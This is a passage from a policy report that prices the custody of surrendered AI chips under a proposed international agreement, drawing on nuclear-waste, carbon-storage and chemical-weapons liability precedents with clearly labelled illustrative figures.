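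After the transfer, the state must repair any leaks and surrender emission allowances for the gas that escapes, so its costs depend partly on the future carbon price. It can recover money from the former operator only if the operator was at fault, for example by being negligent or concealing information.

The rule is still untested. Even a site that closed in 2009, the year of the directive, could not normally pass to the state before 2029, and no country appears to have used the exception that allows an earlier transfer.

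Nepveu argues in *Transfer of responsibility of CO2 storage sites* that the rule's 20-year wait adds practically nothing, because the operator must already have made a convincing safety case to get a permit, and monitoring during injection provides further evidence. This objection is reasonable if the only purpose of waiting is to learn more about the site. But a company that expects to pay for leaks for another 20 years also has a stronger reason to choose a good site and operate it carefully.

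Industry's main complaint is about money. Weber (2017) describes concerns that the financial requirements are too heavy and that some definitions are too vague for operators to know how much risk they are taking on. A storage operator cannot be sure when its liability will end or how much the authority will then ask it to pay, whereas the German utilities paid a fixed price on a fixed date.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

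| Arrangement | Costs rise | The work runs late | Investments earn too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Operators | Operators | Operators |
| United States | Electricity customers through a higher fee, but probably taxpayers in practice | Taxpayers, through damages | Electricity customers or taxpayers, as with rising costs |
| Britain | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, apart from EDF's limited penalty | Taxpayers |
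| Carbon storage before transfer | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Carbon storage after transfer | State, unless the operator was at fault | State | State |

The American entries for costs and investments are uncertain because the fee is currently zero. Congress or the department could revive it, but only plants still running would pay. As more plants close before the government has a new disposal plan, taxpayers will probably have to cover more of any shortfall.

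Swiss operators pay for delays even when they did not cause them. The federal government has to approve the repository, and voters can demand a referendum on it. Operators of carbon storage sites also have to pay for monitoring until an authority approves the transfer, and that authority saves money by waiting.

The American contract seems fairer on this point, since the government promised a date and pays for missing it, but paying has not made it act any faster. Damages come from the Judgment Fund, which needs no yearly vote in Congress and is separate from the Department of Energy's budget. Officials and politicians can therefore postpone a difficult decision about a repository without cutting anything else. Germany avoided similar claims by taking over the storage sites, so its utilities no longer have storage costs to sue for.

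The size of a fund can also be misleading. The American fund invests in US government bonds, and almost 80 percent of the British fund is on deposit with the Treasury. These investments are safe for the funds, but future taxpayers will have to provide the cash when the funds need it. Germany's KENFO can lose money on shares and property, as it did in 2022, but it can raise cash by selling them to buyers other than the German state.

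In principle, Switzerland's arrangement protects taxpayers the most, but only if its operators survive. Britain also began with a private company responsible for its own waste. Six years after privatisation, the company needed emergency aid, and the government had little choice but to take over the duty to top up the fund. Germany and Belgium negotiated while their companies could still pay, and received a premium for taking on the same duty.

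## What duties would surrendered AI hardware leave behind?

Agreements requiring owners to surrender AI chips exist only as proposals. If one came into force, someone would have to move, count and guard the chips, and eventually destroy them or return them to use. Destroying the chips would end most of these duties, but nobody has that option with nuclear waste.

### Which chips owners would give up

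*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Only one, the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would gather chips in monitored sites. The others rely on measures such as inspections, licences and remote off-switches.

The draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. Its storage rules apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, while smaller groups could stay where they are. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

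Data centres with the capacity of more than 10,000 H100s could usually keep operating where they are, under inspection. Owners of clusters with the capacity of fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move them to a shared secure site, but could still use them remotely. These owners would lose some control over their chips without surrendering them.

Surrender would mainly involve chips that owners sold to a government and chips that no longer worked. The draft suggests that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, its operator has to switch it off, and someone has to keep checking that it stays off. Some owners might also give up these working chips rather than pay to house them idle.

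A stricter agreement would produce far more surrendered hardware. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing AI chips, so that a country that broke the agreement would first have to make new ones, which would give others more time to respond. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing the chips, because they think inspectors can monitor chips in use. If monitoring proved unreliable, the case for destruction would be much stronger.

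### The draft's rules on storage and destruction

Each country would have 120 days to find its covered chips, gather them in declared sites and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The country would have to update it at least every 90 days.

The 120-day deadline looks too tight for small clusters. Under the draft's own timetable, authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 H100s by day 100. They have until the second year to deal with the rest.

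Anyone moving chips would need the technical body's approval, and the country would have to give at least 14 days' notice. Inspectors could watch the move, and the technical body could demand records of who held the chips at each stage. In an emergency, a country could move chips first and report the move as soon as it could.

Destruction would also be supervised, and the country would have to use an approved method and submit a destruction certificate. Until it did, broken and surplus chips would count as working ones, because a country could otherwise report chips as scrapped and keep using them in secret. A broken chip would therefore cost as much to guard as a working one.

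The draft leaves the details of destruction to an annex, so the cost per chip will depend on choices negotiators have yet to make. For example, crushing only the processors would probably cost less than destroying whole servers. Recyclers would earn less from the remains because nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for supervised destruction. Countries declared 97 production facilities under the treaty, and Scher and colleagues report that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

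### How inspectors could keep track of stored chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, future chips could prove their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

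Remote checks work poorly for surrendered chips, because a chip without power can't respond to a signal. Stored hardware therefore needs physical counts, cameras and seals. But it is easier to check that nobody is using stored chips than to tell permitted work from forbidden work in a working data centre. An H100 draws about 700 watts when running, while a store full of idle chips should use very little electricity.

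The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work for nuclear material. Scher and colleagues note that it monitors over 700 declared facilities, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. An AI agreement could involve a similar number of large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly enough to power 10,000 H100s. Not all of these contain AI chips, but companies have built many more data centres since then. Moving surrendered chips into a few large stores would reduce the number of sites to inspect.

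### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100 equivalents, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Total capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total sold to about 60 million by the end of 2026.

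The number of physical chips differs from these figures, because some chips are much faster than an H100 and others much slower. Adding up the quarterly estimates from Epoch AI gives about 20.7 million chips:

| Year of sale | Chips (million) | Capacity (million H100s) | Average capacity per chip (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
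| 2025 (last quarter incomplete) | 9.0 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 0.9 |

The count includes chips that owners have since retired and leaves out smaller manufacturers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. It also covers most manufacturers only from 2024. At typical purchase prices, the chips cost about $300 billion in total, or roughly $15,000 each.

Chips sold in 2025 make up 44 percent of the total but 62 percent of the capacity. It costs about as much to count and seal an old chip as a new one, so a custodian would get much less security for its money by guarding the older hardware.

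Concentrated ownership should make most of the inventory easier to compile. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the company using a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some clusters have several owners or serve as collateral for loans. A custodian would need to know who had the right to hand over a chip and whether a lender still had a claim on it.

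Completing the inventory would take investigation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's researchers have traced about 78 percent of the stock to the companies that own it, but only 15 percent to the facilities that house it. Governments could find more by demanding sales records and inspecting buildings.

Smuggled chips would be especially hard to find. Sales records may show who first bought them, but not where they ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of world capacity at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

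### The duties and what drives their cost

The draft's rules, together with the ordinary needs of handling valuable electronics, imply eight duties:

| Duty | What drives the cost | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Number of sites, distance, security on the way | The custodian accepts the chips |
| Inventory | Number of chips, quality of the owner's records | Every chip has a destruction certificate or has returned to use |
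| Guarded storage | Number of stores, level of security, years of storage | The last chip leaves or is destroyed |
| Seals and inspection | Number of stores, frequency of visits, distrust between countries | The last chip leaves or is destroyed |
| Data erasure | Number of storage drives, sensitivity of the data | Someone confirms that the data is gone |
| Destruction | Number of chips, approved method, number of witnesses | The technical body receives the certificate |
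| Waste treatment | Weight, hazardous materials, limits on selling parts | A recycler or disposal site accepts the remains |
| Liability for theft or diversion | Capacity of the chips, chance of a loss | Destruction, except for chips already missing |

Storage, inspection and inventory updates cost money every year, while most of the other work happens once. The price will therefore depend heavily on how long the hardware is stored.

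Guards and inspectors would probably cost more than the buildings needed to store surrendered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100s has a floor area of roughly 2,000 square metres. At that density, the whole stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would fill about 4 square kilometres. Stored chips need less room, because workers can pack them closely and leave out most of the cooling equipment.

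Data erasure matters because owners may surrender whole servers. A chip's working memory generally loses its contents when the power goes off, but a server's drives can hold customer records, military information or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Someone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere. Owners would probably want to erase or remove the drives before handing over the servers, and inspectors would want to confirm that no chips disappeared in the process.

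Destroying the chips need not take long. One machine crushing a chip every second, nonstop, would destroy 20.7 million chips in about 240 days, and ten machines would take about 24 days. Removing the chips from their servers, checking serial numbers and arranging for witnesses would probably take longer than the crushing. The remains would be electronic waste, which recyclers already handle.

The cost of theft is much harder to estimate, because the possible harm has little to do with a chip's price. A thousand of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 43 million dollars and have the capacity of roughly 2,500 H100s. The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Under its assumptions about speed, thieves with the servers and network to run these chips could reach that limit in about five days.

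The authorities might not find a cluster built from stolen chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. A custodian would therefore do better to spend money on preventing theft than to count on recovering the chips.

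A country that wanted to break the agreement might also seize the chips stored on its own territory, where its police and soldiers control access. Locks and local guards offer little protection against this, so other countries would need their own inspectors or a way to disable the chips. The risk of seizure affects who should hold the hardware as well as how much it costs to guard.

### How chips differ from nuclear waste

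Unlike nuclear waste, a stored chip is not dangerous if left alone. The main concern is that the chip still works and someone could use it for a forbidden purpose.

A custodian of surrendered chips mainly has to keep people from taking or running them, and needs no shielding or repository. But people want the chips, while most nuclear waste has little value to anyone.

The custodian of surrendered chips can also end the duty much sooner. Germany can't destroy its waste to avoid paying for a late or expensive repository, but the custodian could destroy the chips if storing them became too expensive and the agreement allowed it. The cost of destruction would then roughly cap future costs, apart from owners' claims and liability for chips already missing.

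Governments might nevertheless keep chips in storage for a long time, because destruction is irreversible and the chips could be useful again if the halt ended. A country that destroyed its chips before its rival did would also be worse off if the agreement collapsed. The draft lets a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, so neither side could be sure the other would stay. Both might prefer to keep paying for guards, even if destroying all the chips would be cheaper.

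### Would old chips become less dangerous?

Existing chips have quickly been losing importance relative to the world's total computing capacity. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose a store holds 5 percent of world capacity, the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 20 million. If world capacity triples every year, the store's share falls to about 0.2 percent after three years. Someone who stole the chips then would be far behind companies with newer ones.

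An agreement that stopped production would prevent this decline. It could even make the stored chips more important, because chips in use wear out. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. If half of the other 19 million failed after five years, the stored chips' share would rise from 5 percent to almost 10 percent, assuming they all still worked.

The draft by Scher and colleagues falls between these cases. It would let factories keep making chips under supervision, but governments could limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. It would also restrict research on faster or more efficient designs. Old chips would therefore stay useful for much longer than they do today.

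Old chips would not become safe even if monitored capacity grew rapidly. A thousand stolen H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about 12 days, no matter how many better chips were in inspected data centres. Those better chips could not legally do the same work, so the stolen ones would still give their holder an advantage.

Better training methods could make old chips more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that progress in algorithms reduces the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities. If the amount needed halved every year, 1,000 chips could do after three years what once took 8,000. The draft restricts research on training methods to slow this, and it lets the technical body propose lower limits. If the research restrictions failed, a custodian might have to tighten security as the chips got older.

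## How could the duty to store, monitor or destroy AI chips be priced?

A state that takes over surrendered AI chips could price the duty as Germany priced its nuclear waste, with a base amount for the expected cost and a risk premium to cover any overrun. No published proposal appears to do this, so the formula and figures below are only illustrative. In an invented example with 100,000 chips and a premium of 35 percent, the charge is about $27 million if the state destroys the chips at once and about $370 million if it stores them for 30 years first.

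### Published figures on the cost of controlling chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes the tasks in detail but does not appear to price them. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether controls are technically feasible, leaving out legal and commercial obstacles, but they expect enforcement to become more expensive as dangerous AI requires less computing power, because more people could then break the rules.

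The closest published figures come from the debate over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project. As Semafor describes it, the United States and China would cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Chips would stay in registered and inspected data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses that the plan's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. In a summary of a podcast episode about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox give a figure of 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre, apparently for verification.

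Both figures are for chips in working data centres, which earn money and already have guards and staff. A store of idle chips has no income, so its custodian needs outside funding for as long as the storage lasts.

### The formula

The charge has the same two parts as the German price:

charge = (1 + *p*) × (*S* × (*k* + *k*^2 + … + *k*^*n*) + *D* × *k*^*n* − *X*)

*S* is the yearly cost of storage and monitoring, and *D* is the cost of destruction, both in today's prices. The chips stay in storage for *n* years, and each year's bill is due at year-end. *X* is the present value of any income from scrap, and *p* is the risk premium.

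The factor *k* combines cost growth and discounting. If each year costs grow by *g* and the invested money earns *r*, then *k* = (1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*).

Scrap income would usually be zero because the draft agreement limits resale, and a cautious state would leave it out anyway. In this formula, expected scrap income lowers both the base amount and the premium, even though relying on uncertain income increases the state's risk.

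### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 |
| Storage and monitoring | $10 million a year |
| Destruction | $20 million |
| Cost growth | 3 percent a year |
| Return on the invested money | 4 percent a year |
| Scrap value | None |

The $10 million would pay for guards, a building and regular inspections.

With these inputs, *k* is 1.03 / 1.04, or about 0.990. In today's money, storing the chips for five years costs $48.6 million and destroying them at the end costs $19.1 million, for a base amount of about $68 million. Over 30 years, storage costs $259.2 million and destruction $15.0 million, for a total of about $274 million.

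The table adds a premium of 35 percent, roughly the German rate, and one of 43 percent, the rate that Belgium's energy minister first announced:

| | Base amount (million dollars) | With 35 percent premium (million dollars) | With 43 percent premium (million dollars) | Charge per chip (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction now | 20 | 27 | 29 | 270–286 |
| Destruction after 5 years | 68 | 91 | 97 | 913–967 |
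| Destruction after 30 years | 274 | 370 | 392 | 3,701–3,920 |

At the 53 percent in Belgium's final calculation, the 30-year charge would be $419 million.

These amounts are small compared with the price of a new chip. Analysts estimate that a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips costs about $4 million and a rack of its newer Rubin chips costs $6 million to $9 million (MPAK, 2026, *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов*). With 72 chips in a rack, that is about $56,000 per Blackwell Ultra chip and $83,000 to $125,000 per Rubin chip, including a share of the rack's other equipment. The 30-year charge is about 7 percent of the price per Blackwell Ultra chip, and the five-year charge is less than 2 percent.

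The charge is a larger share of the price of older, cheaper chips. Over 30 years, it adds up to about a quarter of the average price of AI chips sold by the end of 2025, which was roughly $15,000.

The chip price also allows a rough check on the invented storage cost. At $56,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $5.6 billion, and 0.1 to 1 percent of that is $6 million to $56 million. Five years of storage at $10 million a year would cost $50 million, which is within this range. This only weakly supports the invented cost, because the range is wide and the percentages were meant for working data centres.

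### Setting the charge against compensation

A government that takes chips may owe their owner compensation. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which the constitution allows only if the government pays for it. The compensation depends on what the chips are worth, and the custody charge depends on what it costs to look after them. The state should calculate the two separately, even if it then makes a single payment:

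net payment to the owner = compensation − custody charge

If the 100,000 chips are worth $15,000 each, the owner is due $1.5 billion. After deducting a 30-year charge of $370 million, the state would pay the owner $1.13 billion and would have to put the $370 million into a fund. If it spent that money on something else, it would have nothing set aside for the duty it had taken on.

If the chips are worth only $2,000 each, the compensation is $200 million and the owner owes the state $170 million. Such owners would have a good reason to hide their chips or report them lost. The state could avoid this by capping the charge at the amount of the compensation, but then it would have to cover the rest of the custody cost.

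Old chips could reach this point fairly soon. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, an H100 costs $40,000 and the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the capacity of one H100 would cost about $3,300 after seven years, less than the 30-year custody charge. Newer chips also make old ones less attractive to run. Nvidia expects its Rubin racks to produce about ten times as much AI output per megawatt as the previous generation (Hsiao 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*).

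An agreement could raise the price of existing chips by limiting production, or make them nearly worthless to a private company by limiting their use. The law would therefore need to set a valuation date, probably one before the agreement became public. It would also need to settle whether owners might get their chips back. If so, compensation should cover only the lost use, since paying the full price and later returning the chips would pay the owner twice.

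Deducting the custody charge from the compensation is harder when the company using the chips does not own them. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes a $500 billion arrangement under which technology companies can lease Nvidia chips, with money from investment firms such as Apollo and KKR. If those chips were surrendered, the owner might receive the compensation while the user owed the custody charge. The deduction would then be unfair unless the lease or the law assigned both to the same company.

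### How the length of storage sets the price

Storing the chips for two years costs about as much as destroying them all. Each further year adds $7 million to $10 million to the base amount. Storing them forever would require about $1.03 billion, even without a premium.

The discount rate matters less than it does for nuclear waste, at least if the chips are stored for a short time. If the fund earns 2 percent a year instead of 4, the base amount for five years of storage rises by 7 percent, to about $73 million. For 30 years of storage, it rises by 38 percent, to about $377 million, a larger increase than a 35 percent premium would cover.

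Misjudging how long the chips will be stored is much more expensive. If the state charges for five years but stores the chips for 30, the cost is about four times the base amount. A 35 percent premium on the five-year plan brings in $23.7 million, which pays for about two and a half more years, and a 43 percent premium pays for about three.

The nuclear premiums therefore cannot be copied directly. Suppose storage will last either five years or 30. A 35 percent premium on the five-year plan covers the average cost only if the chance of 30-year storage is below about 11 percent. If that chance is one in five, the premium must be 61 percent, which still leaves nothing for other overruns.

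Both periods are plausible. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for a much longer one. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) over several years, and strong controls on misuse. Nobody can forecast when researchers and governments will meet them.

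Better monitoring technology could shorten storage by allowing some chips to return to permitted work under secure built-in controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions of these controls would take two to five years to develop, and they think existing chips could be retrofitted in another one to two years. A state that expects this to work could plan for perhaps five to seven years of storage, but it would be taking a risk on technology that does not exist yet.

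### Who may end the storage

The right to destroy the chips is worth a lot of money to the custodian if it reserves the part of the base amount meant for destruction. Without that right, the custodian's price has to account for the possibility of guarding the chips for decades.

Under the draft agreement, a custodian could not decide alone whether to destroy the chips. The United States and China, the first two members of the agreement's governing council, could each veto decisions by the technical body that supervises destruction. Either government could therefore keep chips in storage while someone else paid for the storage.

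A government that fears the agreement will collapse will want to keep its chips, and it might have good reason to. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a country has broken a rule, but cannot give the country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology and relative power change.

A contract could deal with this by making any government that blocks destruction pay for the extra years of storage. In the example, a veto would cost that government about $10 million a year in today's prices. This is a small sum for a government, so the rule would protect the custodian's budget but do little to shorten the storage.

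The opposite problem arises if the custodian may destroy the chips whenever it likes and keep any money left over. It could collect $91 million for five years of storage, destroy everything immediately for $20 million and keep $71 million. To prevent this, the contract should require the custodian to refund any years of storage it does not provide.

### Four contracts compared

Suppose that the owner and the state plan for five years, but the chips stay in storage for 30. The extra 25 years cost about $207 million in today's money. Four types of contract would divide that cost as follows, using the 35 percent premium where there is one:

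| Contract | Owner's payment at the start | Extra cost left after any premium | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | $91 million | $183 million | State |
| Cap with acceptance criteria | $91 million | $183 million | State, for the chips it has accepted |
| Periodic review | $68 million | $207 million | Owner, or the state if the owner fails |
| Transfer after verified destruction | None; the owner pays each bill as it comes | $207 million | Owner, or the state if the owner fails |

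A full transfer suits an owner that wants a fixed price and a state that doubts the owner will last. If the custodian kept paying for storage and set nothing aside for destruction, the $91 million would run out in the tenth year with all the chips still in storage.

Whether the state should accept the premium depends on how much it could otherwise collect from the owner. Suppose the state sees a 30 percent chance that storage will last 30 years. The premium is then a good deal on average only if the state expects to recover less than about 38 percent of the extra cost. That may be realistic for a start-up with large debts, but it seems too pessimistic for Microsoft or Google.

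The state could cap the owner's liability only for chips that meet acceptance criteria. Belgium's rule that badly packaged waste remains the operator's responsibility would be easy to adapt to chips. The custodian could require that serial numbers match the register, that the owner has erased or removed all drives, and that no lender has a claim on the hardware. If 5,000 chips failed the check, the owner would have to fix the problems and pay for the chips' custody until then.

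Such criteria don't limit how long chips are stored, and a chip in perfect order still needs guarding. The parties could solve this by capping time as well as quantity. The $91 million would then buy 500,000 chip-years (100,000 chips for five years each), and the owner would pay a fee for any more. The owner would again bear the loss from a long halt, and would no longer have a fixed price.

Under periodic review, the owner pays no premium because it keeps the duty to top up the fund, as Swiss nuclear operators do. If the first review, after five years, extended storage by another five, the owner would owe about $55 million. Each later five-year extension would cost about 16 percent more than the one before. If the first review instead showed that storage would last another 25 years, and the owner had to pay for all of it at once, it would owe about $251 million, nearly four times the original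 payment.

Five-year extensions are easier for the owner to afford, but they leave the state more exposed if the owner fails later. A guarantee from a bank or a parent company would reduce that exposure. The owner also has little influence over how long the halt lasts, which determines its bill. The contract could let the owner demand at each review that the chips be destroyed, and any government that refused would take over the cost.

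The state could take over liability only after chip owners show that their chips have been destroyed, just as European operators of carbon storage sites must first show that the gas will stay in place. This would give owners a strong reason to destroy the chips quickly, since doing so now costs $20 million, while keeping them for 30 years costs $274 million.

The state takes on very little liability for destroyed chips, because they need no monitoring. The main remaining risk is that the destruction certificate is false, so owners should stay liable if a chip listed as destroyed later turns up in a data centre.

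This contract works badly if governments want to keep the chips, because owners would then pay for storage that they are not allowed to end. Letting an owner guard the chips itself is also dangerous, because a company close to bankruptcy may stop paying its guards. A public custodian could instead hold the chips from the start and bill the owner.

### The harm from diverted chips

A premium for cost overruns does not cover the harm that stolen or seized chips could cause. In the five-year example, the 35 percent premium comes to $23.7 million. Replacing 1,000 stolen H100s would cost about $40 million, before counting any harm the thieves did with them.

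The formula can reward poor security. If the custodian halves its yearly spending to $5 million, theft becomes easier, yet the five-year base amount falls to about $43 million and the premium the state charges for risk falls to about $15 million.

The danger could also grow after the state has fixed the price, because better training methods make old chips more useful. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year.

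A theft from a store would add to the chips already missing. *Introducing Plan A*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025, three times as many as in the example. The theft would therefore matter less if the thief were a country that already had a secret stockpile than if it were a group that had no chips before.

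### Insurance, bonds and penalties

**Insurance** could cover the replacement value of the chips, since they have a market price and insurers have experience with theft. An insurer would probably also require good locks, alarms and regular counts, which would make theft less likely. The wider harm is much harder to insure. As with nuclear waste, insurers have no past record to base a price on, and no company could pay for the worst cases. A policy would have to cap the payout, and everyone else would bear any harm above the cap.

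Under a **bond**, a private custodian would deposit money with an independent body and lose some of it for every chip missing at an inspection. The deposit only needs to be large enough to make selling chips unprofitable, even if the possible harm is greater. If a stolen chip sells for *G* and inspectors detect a share *d* of losses, the custodian should lose more than *G* / *d* for each missing chip they detect.

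At a price of $40,000 and a detection rate of 80 percent, the bond would have to be $50,000 per chip, or $50 million for 1,000 chips. But buyers who cannot get chips legally might pay far more than the normal price. At $200,000 a chip, the bond for 1,000 chips would have to be $250 million. Bonds also do little to stop outsiders from stealing chips, except by giving the custodian a reason to guard them well.

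The state could deduct **penalties** from the compensation it already owes. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* recommends that companies automatically repay public support in proportion to any breach, as shown by independent data rather than the companies' own statements. Similarly, the state could withhold part of an owner's compensation until inspectors had matched every chip to the register. If it withheld 10 percent of $1.5 billion, it could deduct $50,000 for each of 3,000 missing chips without having to pursue a bankrupt company for the money.

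Once the custodian has accepted the chips, the former owner can no longer protect them, so the custodian should bear the penalties for any later losses. These penalties should be much lower for losses the custodian reports promptly. Otherwise, a custodian that discovers a theft has a reason to hide it, and the authorities lose time when they might still find the chips.

None of these tools works well against a government that seizes chips on its own territory. Its courts may refuse to enforce a penalty, and it may be willing to lose a deposit to gain a lead in AI. Other countries would still have to rely on their own inspectors or on a way to disable the chips.

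Governments should also consider the possible harm when deciding whether to store the chips at all, even if they cannot charge anyone for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year of storage carries a one in 1,000 chance of a diversion that causes $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is then $100 million a year, ten times the cost of storage and monitoring. Keeping the chips would then make sense only if having them available later is worth more than about $110 million a year to the governments concerned, or about $1,100 per chip per year.

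## Who should pay for the duty and hold it under an international agreement?

Arms control offers two precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each country pays to destroy its own weapons, and doing so cost the United States at least $31 billion. Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the United States also paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, because it feared that someone might otherwise steal or sell them. A government may also want to use the AI chips it stores, a problem that does not arise with nuclear waste.

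### Dividing the duties among three parties

Germany could leave each duty with the utilities or move it to the state. An international agreement adds other governments and perhaps an international body. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a five-year plan has a base amount of $68 million, and storing the chips for 25 years longer than planned costs another $207 million. The company could pay the $68 million, its home state could run the store, and all the members could share the $207 million. Other splits are possible, but each party has its own weaknesses:

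| Party | Duty to act | Duty to fund | Duty to top up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Knows the hardware, but may fail or misuse it | Can pay at the start, especially out of compensation | Can pay only while it survives |
| Home state | Has police and buildings, but may want the chips | Can raise taxes | Can raise taxes, but may leave the agreement |
| International body | Can supply neutral inspectors, but needs the host country's cooperation | Depends on members' contributions | Depends on members agreeing to pay more |

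An international body has no taxpayers, so its promise to cover an overrun depends on its members' willingness to pay. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. They would have to agree on the budget and on each member's share, so either country could block the money for inspections. The draft doesn't specify who would pay for storing or destroying chips. A prepaid fund like KENFO would keep a storage site running for a while if a member stopped contributing.

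The agreement would also have to define the home state, because a company in one country may keep its chips in another. The draft makes each country responsible for the chips within its jurisdiction. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could therefore have to pay to guard hardware it never owned, unless the agreement let it charge the company or the company's government.

### Chemical weapons: each country pays for its own

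*Article IV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, requires each country to pay to destroy its own chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects their storage and destruction, and the country must pay for these inspections too unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise.

An exception applies to countries that already inspect each other under a separate agreement. The Council can limit the OPCW to checks that supplement the countries' own inspections, and the OPCW's members share the cost of those checks on the scale used for United Nations contributions. A similar rule could suit AI chips, because Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check each other's compliance alongside the technical body.

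The Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries until April 2007, ten years in all, to destroy their chemical weapons. It allowed extensions of up to five years, according to the Italian research institute IAI. The United States missed both deadlines. *Train Wreck* (Koplow, 2013) calls this a violation of one of the treaty's most fundamental provisions. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, more than two months before a further deadline (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The OPCW (2023) confirmed that this was also the last weapon in any country's declared stockpile.

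The cost rose even more dramatically than the delay:

| Date of figure | Cost of the US programme | Completion date |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion (estimate) | September 1994 (planned) |
| 1995 | $11.9 billion (estimate) | April 2004 (planned) |
| 2023 | $31 billion (official total) | July 2023 (actual) |

The estimates come from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and the final figure comes from the U.S. State Department (2023). Other totals are higher. Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022) puts the money Congress had provided since 1986 at more than $41.7 billion in 2021 prices. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) quotes an outside estimate of about $40 billion.

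Inflation explains only part of the increase. If another party had taken over the whole liability in 1985 for the estimated cost plus Belgium's 53 percent premium, it would have received about $2.6 billion for a task that eventually cost at least $31 billion.

Chip destruction should be much easier to price, because the worst problems came from the chemical weapons' toxicity. Trucks can carry AI chips to a central crusher without endangering the towns along the way. The Army first planned three central incinerators for the weapons, but moving them between sites was highly controversial. In 1988, it announced a plant at each of the eight storage sites on the US mainland instead, and Congress later banned the transport. Lawsuits, permits and the search for alternatives to incineration caused further delays. *DOD destroys last chemical weapons in arsenal* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the last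 two sites held about a tenth of the stockpile, that destroying it cost $13.5 billion, and that closing the plants was expected to cost another $2.5 billion.

The history still supports the view that the country that chooses the method should pay for it. The United States decided that local safety was worth a slower and more expensive programme, and American taxpayers paid for it. If all the treaty's members had shared the bill, they would have paid for a decision that only the United States could make.

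The rule worked less well for countries short of money. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stockpile, but said it could not afford to destroy them on time. In response, a European group led by Germany built one destruction plant, and the United States helped build another at Shchuch'ye. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017.

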